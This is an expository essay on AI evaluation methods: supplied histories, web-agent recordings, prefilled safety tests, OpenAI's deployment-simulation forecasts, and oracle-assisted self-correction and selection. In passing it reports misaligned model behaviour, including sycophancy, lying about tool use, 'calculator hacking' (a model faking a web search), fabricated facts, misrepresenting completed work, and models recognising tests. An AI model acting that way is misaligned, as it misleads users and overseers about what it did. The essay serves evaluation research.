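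Suppose the boiler company's evaluator writes a conversation up to the customer's latest message. The customer says the boiler has gone out, an ideal reply asks whether there is a smell of gas, and the customer says yes. The chatbot then gives sound advice and passes. With a real customer, it might never have asked about gas and gone straight to restarting the boiler. The test misses that mistake and its consequences because the evaluator supplied the earlier reply. If the evaluator had instead copied the history from the company's previous chatbot, the new one might have had to continue from bad advice it would never have given. A supplied history can therefore make a test easier or harder than real use, depending on who wrote it.

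### Compounding error

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of which must succeed, and the system gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, that is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. A test that puts the system back on the correct path after each step measures $p$, so it gives 95% however long the task is. That figure is accurate for individual steps, but it overstates how often a user would get the whole task done.

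In a conversation, a mistake may also make later mistakes more likely. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time until its first mistake and 60% of the time afterward. By the tenth reply, $0.95^9 \approx 63\%$ of conversations still have no mistakes in their history, so the tenth reply is correct in about $0.63 \times 0.95 + 0.37 \times 0.60 \approx 82\%$ of conversations. The average over all ten replies is 88%. A test that supplies correct answers as the history would show 95% at every turn, because the chatbot would never have to reply after a mistake.

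Agents can also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but corrects four out of five of those errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ of ten-step tasks. A test that resets after each step can't measure this either, because the reset removes each error before the agent can correct it.

### Conversations with the correct answers filled in

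Researchers ran into this problem early in conversational question answering, where a system answers a series of questions about a passage. The standard test on QuAC, a dataset of conversations between pairs of people, asked the system the stored questions one by one, but filled its history with the human's correct answers instead of its own. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared this test with a version that kept the system's own answers in the history, and with 1,446 live conversations between crowdworkers and four systems. The crowdworkers also judged the systems' 15,059 answers.

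| System | Correct answers supplied (F1) | Own answers in the history (F1) | Live conversations (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every system's F1 score fell by between 6.5 and 15.3 points when the conversation history contained its own answers instead of the correct ones. GraphFlow beat BERT when the history contained the correct answers, but came last in the other two tests.

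Part of that loss comes from the script. In one stored conversation, the first question asks for the name of a band's first song and the second is "How did it fare?" If the system couldn't answer the first question, "it" refers to nothing, and a real person would have asked something else. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations and found that 23% of the questions became invalid in this way. Rewriting the broken questions brought the automatic test somewhat closer to human judgment, but the two still agreed on which of two systems had done better for fewer than 70% of passages.

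The live figures are higher than either F1 score partly because a human judge accepts any correct answer and because people asked more open and unanswerable questions, which were easy for the systems. The table therefore can't show how much a supplied history inflates absolute scores, but the change in ranking is more reliable.

*MultiVerse* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with 18 models that read both images and text, using 647 conversations of about four turns written by GPT-4o. Models generally did worse with their own history than with the supplied one, by as much as 44.64% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With the supplied history, the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 9.1 points on the first turn to 31.8 on the fourth, even though the questions were designed to get harder. The researchers think models learn from the good answers in the supplied history. GPT-4o also graded the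 replies, using its own answers as the reference, so some of the improvement may come from imitating GPT-4o's style.

A model's own earlier replies can also help it. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks with a pass or fail result, the change turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%.

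Some of these reversals are probably noise. When the researchers repeated a selection of edits to single replies, only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs. But the differences between tasks were large. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier replies contained usable code. An evaluator who replaces a model's history can't assume that the error will be small or always in the same direction. The replay also kept the user's messages fixed, though a real user who received only "Acknowledged" would soon have written something different.

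### Web agents on recorded paths

For a web agent, the supplied history is usually a recording of a person completing a task on a website, with every page and action stored in the dataset. In the test, the agent sees a stored page and proposes an action, which a program compares with the person's action. The agent then sees the next stored page, whatever it proposed. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the same procedure for phone apps, with the history rebuilt from the recording at each step, so the practice is current.

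*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) directly compares several agents' performance on 90 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of recordings, with their performance on the live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers updated details such as flight dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked.

| Agent | Whole tasks completed, recorded path | Whole tasks completed, live website |
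|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3.3% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V, with people locating the button or field it described | 13.3% | 51.1% |

Here the supplied history made every agent look worse. A task can often be done in several ways, but the recording contains only one, so every other route counts as a failure. The agent also cannot go back and correct itself. SeeAct with GPT-4V matched the recorded action on about 38% of single steps. For six independent steps, the compounding formula would give a success rate of 0.3%, far below the roughly 38% of whole tasks the agent completed on live websites.

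Single-step scores also put two of the models in the wrong order. On new tasks from familiar websites, FLAN-T5-XL matched 53.5% of the recorded steps and GPT-4 matched 32.3%, but GPT-4 completed more live tasks, by a small margin of 12 to 8.

*UItron* (2025) likewise reports that the same model consistently does better in live apps than on recorded paths, and attributes this to the freedom to explore and recover. *OpenCUA* (2025), however, gives some evidence for using recordings. Its recorded test accepts several valid actions at each step, and its step scores correlated clearly with success on live tasks of up to 15 steps. Recordings like this may therefore be good enough for ranking agents during development, but they don't measure the share of tasks that a user would see completed.

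Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. By human judgment, OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of them and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, while four other agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. The paper contrasts these results with scores of nearly 90% that developers had reported on WebVoyager. WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the contrast doesn't show the effect of supplying history. WebVoyager had easier tasks and an unreliable automatic grader. An agent that could only search Google and open a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

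Two other findings in the paper do concern recordings. Of 650 tasks sampled from Mind2Web, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotator because it explored the site and checked its own work. Comparing its steps with the recorded path would have marked much of that successful behaviour as wrong.

Newer results on Online-Mind2Web vary widely. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 runs used SeeAct with GPT-5 and completed 42.3% of tasks. *Avenir-Web* (2026) reports 53.7% with Gemini 3 Pro. Its success rate fell from 74.1% on easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, to 30.3% on hard tasks, which take at least eleven. Compounding error would produce such a decline, although long tasks may also have harder steps. These figures are from February 2026 or earlier, and current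 models may well do better.

Live tests avoid the supplied history, but their scores can depend on which tasks evaluators keep, because websites block bots and tasks go out of date. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) puts current WebVoyager scores at about 85% to 90%, but only on tasks that evaluators still considered feasible. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 left after the researchers removed blocked and outdated ones. On Online-Mind2Web, removing 20 of the 300 tasks raised the agent's score only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

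### Continuing an older model's conversation

The web recordings and the QuAC conversations gave the system a correct history. To test how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic instead used histories in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. These were real conversations, shared anonymously by users through a feedback button, in which people had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. Anthropic had newer models continue them from the middle, a technique known as prefilling. The earlier Opus 4.1 gave an appropriate reply in only 36% of these conversations, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 91%.

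Prefilling makes the test harder because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. If a previous reply went along with a user's belief that nobody could help, a good next reply has to contradict it. According to Anthropic, the scores show only whether a newer model can recover from the behaviour of a "less aligned version of itself", and don't predict how well Claude will handle a conversation it has conducted from the start. Anthropic also ran the test without Claude's system prompt, which is part of the deployed system.

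The scores don't show how much harder the supplied history made the task. In Anthropic's ordinary multi-turn evaluation on the same subject, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.1 in 56%. Opus 4.5 therefore scored higher on the prefilled test, which was supposed to be harder, but the two evaluations used different scenarios. Isolating the effect of the history would require testing the same user and problem twice, once with the old replies and once with the new model's own. The gap between the best and worst models was wider on the prefilled test, at 55 percentage points compared with 30 on the ordinary one.

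Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushback, which it had reduced in Opus 4.5 because users can find it excessive. This time Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. In live conversations, where another Claude model played out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. A model may therefore seldom become sycophantic by itself and still seldom recover when a conversation already contains sycophantic replies it didn't write. Its behaviour in a new conversation depends mostly on the first tendency, which the prefilled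 test doesn't measure.

### Forecasting from real conversations

Another option is to supply histories that closely resemble those the new model will meet. In June 2026, OpenAI published a forecasting method built on this idea, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user message.
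2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real traffic with the same instructions and compare the results.

The new model generates the graded reply, but any earlier replies in the conversation come from its predecessor. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, file attachments, OpenAI's coding tool and traffic through the API, the interface for software developers. GPT-5 Thinking graded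 the replies in 20 categories, of which 11 were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results used to check them. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

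The simulation succeeded most clearly at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with Challenging Prompts, a test from OpenAI's system cards made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. Three of the six Challenging Prompts errors concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it predicted no change. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

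Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-model pairs. A high correlation is easier to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the actual rates have a correlation of just under 0.9 with both the simulation's forecasts and the old rates of GPT-5.2.

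| Category (incidents per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The results did not support the team's registered hypothesis that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, in which every rate stays the same as with the last model. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of incidents. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.6567$, with support requiring a value below 0.05). An intermediate analysis gave $p = 0.199$ before the team corrected a transcription error in one GPT-5.2 rate that had favoured the simulation.

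The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, emphasises the categories with large changes because they matter most for a release decision. This emphasis is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which categories will have large changes.

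The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Repeating the old rate of 11.0 would have been much closer. The simulation did better at discovering the behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers ran their automatic search on a simulated GPT-5.1 release, the search would have caught the problem in advance.

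### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the supplied conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations after release. Write $r(5.4)$ for the actual rate of some misbehaviour, and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the simulated rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. Then

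$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the full forecast error. In the first fraction on the right, only the supplied conversations differ, and in the second, only the test environment differs. The two errors can partly cancel if one is an overestimate and the other an underestimate.

For the largest errors, the environment mattered more. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the use of supplied histories, because in ordinary chat, continuing a close predecessor's conversations distorted the rates far less than running the model in an inaccurate copy of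 the product.

The result covers only one reply per conversation and two models that people use in similar ways. The researchers report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. A new model with very different abilities could change what people ask for, which would make the old conversations a poorer guide.

Another advantage of real conversations as test material is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When asked to classify records of its own behaviour, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

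Tools are harder to reproduce. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, and the files and web pages that its predecessor saw may have changed. OpenAI experimented with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using a second model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, when a third model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The original session becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old one's, a weakness that web recordings share.

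The method also can't detect behaviour that doesn't appear in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and treats it as a complement to red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's recent traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The failure rates in these replies correlated at 0.65 with those in real traffic, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. These estimates are too imprecise to certify a failure rate,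 but they can distinguish a common problem from a very rare one. In the three releases that Williams and colleagues studied, WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic.

A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognise deception, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although estimates of how often models concealed uncertainty became much worse. Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. An OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the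 same order, but it was also from OpenAI.

About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, so most supply little history. The sample also includes few long tasks that use tools. In the six categories most connected to such tasks, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

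## What does a result obtained with an oracle measure?

Even when the system writes every turn itself, an evaluator can help it by using the answer key during the test. The evaluator can use the key as an oracle to tell the system when to stop revising, to choose the best of several attempts, or to supply the document that contains the answer. Suppose the boiler company's chatbot has to diagnose an error code. The evaluator might reject wrong diagnoses until the right one appears, let the chatbot make ten diagnoses and count only the best, or give it the correct page of the manual. A customer with a broken boiler doesn't know the right diagnosis, so they can't give the chatbot this help.

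### Being told when to stop

Suppose a system answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. An oracle compares each answer with the answer key and lets the system retry only the wrong ones. The system then picks one of the three remaining options at random. A third of these guesses are right, so accuracy rises to $0.70 + 0.30/3 = 80\%$. A second retry would raise it to 90% and a third to 100%, although the system has no skill at correcting itself.

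The oracle helps by giving wrong answers another chance and by protecting right answers from change. Write $a$ for the initial accuracy, $f$ for the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $b$ for the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)f.$$

An oracle that stops the loop at the first right answer sets $b$ to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Without the oracle, the system has to choose which answers to change. If it changes half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, guessing among the other options, it corrects 5 answers in every 100 and makes 7 right ones wrong, so accuracy drops from 70% to 68%.

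### The self-correction papers of 2023

In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer questions from eight reasoning benchmarks, look for problems in its answers and write improved ones. The model could revise each answer up to twice, and revision stopped once the answer matched the correct one. Accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks, including from 77.95% to 85.43% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

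An appendix gives the results obtained without the answer key. Accuracy fell on seven of the eight benchmarks. It fell to 72.83% on GSM8K, and from 64.56% to 46.06% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. With the key, accuracy on CommonSenseQA had risen to 68.11%. Kim and colleagues disclosed the stopping rule in the main text and warned that performance drops without it. However, in the caption of their main results table, they credit the method with better reasoning on all eight benchmarks and don't mention the answer key, so someone citing the table could easily miss that it was used.

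Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had agents write notes on why an attempt had failed and read them before trying again. They tested this on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program compared the agent's answer with the correct one and gave the agent the result. A GPT-4 agent that searched Wikipedia for itself improved from 39% to 51% accuracy. The notes helped, because retrying without them solved none of the questions that the agent had failed the first time. But without the correct answers, the program could not have identified which questions to retry.

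In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reproduced these gains by using the answer key to decide when to stop the loop. They then removed the key and let the models revise twice.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
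| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

All six gains turned into losses. Some of the losses are tiny. GPT-3.5's loss on HotPotQA amounts to one question out of 100, but its loss on CommonSenseQA is much larger. Huang and colleagues think the instruction to find problems pushed the model towards another option, since the wrong options in that test often look relevant.

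They also calculated what random guessing would achieve with the same oracle. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, and two rounds of guessing among the remaining ones would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9% and GPT-4 to 91.0%. Self-criticism therefore did 1.8 percentage points better than guessing for GPT-3.5 and 5.5 points worse than guessing for GPT-4.

### Self-correction since then

Developers can also use the answer key to train a model to correct itself, then withhold the key during the test. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). On 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the trained model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. Before training, revising its answers had lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. The researchers call this the first significantly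 positive result for self-correction without outside help.

The model mainly learned to leave correct answers unchanged. The share of problems where it changed a correct answer to an incorrect one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

Kumar and colleagues also found that how well a model corrects supplied mistakes poorly predicts how well it corrects its own. They trained one version of Gemini 1.0 Pro on stored pairs of wrong and right answers, and another with their own method. The two versions repaired similar shares of a different model's faulty programs, 59.8% and 60.6%. But when each version revised its own work on a second set of programming problems, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the one trained on stored pairs and rose by 12.2 points for the other.

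Two papers from 2026 clearly label their oracle results and also report results without the oracle. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues had eight open models reason in separate steps, find the first wrong step and resume from just before it. In one condition, an oracle told the model whenever its final answer was wrong. In the other, the model checked its own answer and went back to its original one if the checks were inconclusive. The figures below are simple averages of the published results on five test sets.

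| Model | First answer | With the oracle | With its own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.5% | 81.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 46.0% | 77.3% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2% | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 45.5% | 22.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B kept about two thirds of its gain without the oracle, Llama 70B kept a fifth, and the smallest model ended up worse than it started. Some of the gain comes from writing in separate steps and appears before any revision.

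The oracle figures also include multiple-choice tests, where repeated guessing raises the score. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, Llama 3B's score rose from 20% to 63% with the oracle but only to 29% with its own checks. Someone guessing at random, without repeating a rejected option, would reach 100% within three retries, so the 63% is weak evidence that the model can correct its reasoning.

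Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five models 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning. The oracle told the model only whether its first answer was right, and the model then answered again. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than after unaided reflection, in which the models reconsidered their answers without the oracle. Unaided reflection often lowered accuracy, so the oracle's gain over the first answer can be smaller. GPT-4o scored 80.1% at first, 79.1% after unaided reflection and 86.5% with the oracle, which is 7.4 points above unaided reflection but 6.4 above its first answer.

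A model can also gain accuracy while being poor at correcting its errors. When an answer is known to be wrong, guessing at random among the other three options succeeds a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but Mistral Large corrected only 17.1%. With the oracle, Mistral's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.6%. Keeping every right answer and guessing again on the wrong ones would have raised it to 83.3%.

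In separate tests without the oracle, reflection lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer just by rereading its own, which is too strong as a general rule. Human annotators in the same study improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average when they revised their own answers without an oracle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved significantly on a test about the order of events, from 53.0% to 54.8% over ten runs, although the paper states that no model improved significantly. The results do show that asking a model to reconsider doesn't reliably help by itself. GPT-5.2 was the newest model in any of these self-correction experiments, so current models may revise better.

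### Choosing the best of several attempts

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.2, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. Evaluators call this measure pass@k, where $k$ is the number of attempts. A user who receives one attempt chosen at random gets a correct answer only 20% of the time. To reach 89%, the product would need a way to identify a correct attempt whenever there is one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between pass@k and what a real selection method achieves the generation-verification gap.

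Attempts at the same task are rarely as independent as the formula assumes. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) had a Qwen model write five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and repeated this with three random seeds. The first program was correct 72.33% of the time. If every problem were equally hard and attempts were independent, at least one of the five would be correct 99.8% of the time. In fact, at least one was correct 84.07% of the time, because the model tended to fail repeatedly on the same problems.

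Hu then compared ways of choosing from the same five programs, over 2,888 sets.

| How the program was chosen | Correct | Wrong first program replaced by a right one | Right first program replaced by a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 72.33% | – | – |
| A smaller model from another family | 74.31% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests that a model wrote | 75.03% | 80 | 2 |
| A model from the same family | 75.83% | 199 | 98 |
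| Public tests supplied with the problem | 80.47% | 235 | 0 |
| Oracle | 84.07% | 339 | 0 |

A selection method's gain is the number of times it replaces a wrong first program with a right one, minus the number of times it does the reverse, divided by 2,888. The same-family model picked a right program in 199 of the 339 cases where the first was wrong and another was right, but it lost half that benefit by rejecting first programs that already worked. A user with no tests for their problem could expect at most 75.83% from these methods. Hu labels the oracle result not deployable.

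Extra attempts often add few correct answers to choose from. On GPQA, the first attempt was wrong and one of the other four was right in only 3.03% of cases, and accuracy fell when a model chose among the attempts. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a similar limit for questions about videos. No verifier (a model that judges the attempts) beat a majority vote among the attempts where that vote was already close to the best observed result. On one benchmark, a verifier also did slightly better answering the questions itself than choosing among another model's answers. A gain from selection may therefore partly reflect the verifier's own ability to solve the problem.

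In a safety test, an oracle that selects the best reply can hide almost every failure. Suppose 4% of the boiler chatbot's replies are harmful, and the evaluator keeps the safest of five independent replies to each question. The test then records a failure only when all five are harmful, which happens about once in ten million questions. Customers still get harmful replies 4% of the time.

Someone who wants harmful help can instead keep asking until the chatbot gives it. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful reply is $1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%$. They need no answer key if they can recognise a reply that serves their purpose. Scoring the worst of several replies is therefore a realistic way to measure deliberate misuse, but a score based on the safest reply doesn't match any user's experience of the product.

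### Supplying the right document

Shinn and colleagues also gave models the passages needed to answer the HotPotQA questions, to test reasoning separately from search. Before any reflection, GPT-4 scored 68% with the passages and 39% when it had to search Wikipedia. Two older OpenAI models showed similar gaps, 57% against 26% and 60% against 30%. Search may not account for the whole difference, since the two set-ups also used different prompts and different numbers of worked examples.

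GPT-4 scored 80% when it was given the passages and told after each wrong answer that it was wrong. This was about twice its score when it searched for the passages itself and got no such signal. If the boiler company tested its chatbot with the correct manual page already in the prompt, it would learn how well the chatbot reads a manual, but the test would not catch any case where the chatbot opened the manual for the wrong boiler.

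### When the number is a true upper bound

An oracle score is an upper bound for a system that must return one of the attempts the oracle chose from. In Hu's experiment, no selection method could exceed 84.07% on those sets of five programs, because in the remaining cases every program was wrong. The same is true of a stopping oracle if the system would have written the same sequence of answers without it, because any other stopping rule must also return an answer from that sequence.

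The bound no longer holds if the deployed system can make more attempts, or can repair a program instead of choosing one. It also fails if the oracle changes what the system writes. Tao and colleagues told each model that its previous answer was incorrect, which added new information to the prompt. Their oracle result measures how well the models answer with that information, and a different revision method could do better without the information.

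In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 60.1% with an oracle when it wrote its reasoning as continuous text. It averaged 71.5% without an oracle when it reasoned in separate steps and checked its own answers. The oracle result was therefore not the model's ceiling, since the model scored more than 11 points higher without one.

Giving a system the right document yields an upper bound on its performance only if that document never distracts the system and no other source would have helped it more. Expert answers, such as physician-written answers for a health chatbot, are not necessarily an upper bound either, because a model may write better ones.

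Even valid upper bounds can rank two systems in the wrong order, because the system with the higher bound may be worse at choosing among its options. Zhang (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, studied software that decides which algorithm to run on a problem. Some designs work in two steps, choosing a family of algorithms and then a member of that family. Researchers often score the first step as if the second were perfect. When Zhang scored the complete system instead, one two-step design's lead over a single-step design shrank from 33 points to 20. The apparent winner changed in four of ten comparisons.

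### The case for testing with an oracle

A system that fails to correct itself may not have detected its errors, or it may have detected them but failed to fix them. An oracle helps distinguish the two. In Tao and colleagues' maths test, models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. With an oracle, however, the weaker models corrected fewer errors than guessing would have.

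Samanta and colleagues' models had more trouble detecting wrong answers than correcting them. They corrected many answers when the oracle identified the wrong ones. But when a model checked its own answers, without the rule that restored the original answer, it made 10.9% of its right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of its wrong ones. A developer with this result would know to work on detection first.

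For some tasks, the deployed system can have the oracle too. Huang and colleagues accept this for programming, where software can run a program against tests that specify what the program should do. In Kim and colleagues' computer tasks, the model rewrote a command until the computer could execute it, a check that doesn't require the right answer. If the product includes the same checker, a score obtained with it measures the product's performance.

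But such a checker has to be complete. Shinn and colleagues had their programming agent write its own tests, because they considered a score for a single submission invalid if the agent had used the benchmark's own tests. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The agent's tests were much less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

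The boiler chatbot has no equivalent of a complete test suite. A customer can test a suggested repair by trying it, but trying bad advice about a gas leak can cause the accident that the safety evaluation was supposed to prevent.

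## What is grading stored answers good for?

The boiler company can put a filter between the chatbot and the customer to catch dangerous replies before they reach the customer. To check that the filter works, someone has to run it on replies that experts have already judged. Suppose heating engineers assemble 100 dangerous replies and 100 sound ones, and the filter flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 5 of the sound ones. Its recall, the share of harmful replies that it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake, is 5%. The chatbot need not have written any of these replies, because the system under test is the filter, and the test scores the verdicts it actually gives.

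Stored replies suit this job better than fresh ones. If the chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000, collecting 100 of them would take about a million fresh replies and people to read them all. The engineers can write 100 themselves. If the filter catches 90 of those, the 95% interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%, provided that it will meet similar replies in use. Some material also should not be generated anew for every test. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tests graders on stored responses that cover child sexual abuse and self-harm. If the company runs several filters on the same stored replies, any difference in their scores comes from the filters.

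| What the company tests | How it uses stored answers | Claim that the score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A grader | People and the grader mark the same replies | How often the grader agrees with people on replies like these |
| A rubric | Engineers check that good advice outscores bad | Whether the rubric ranks these replies as experts would |
| A content filter | The filter sorts dangerous and sound replies | Recall and false-positive rate on these kinds of reply |
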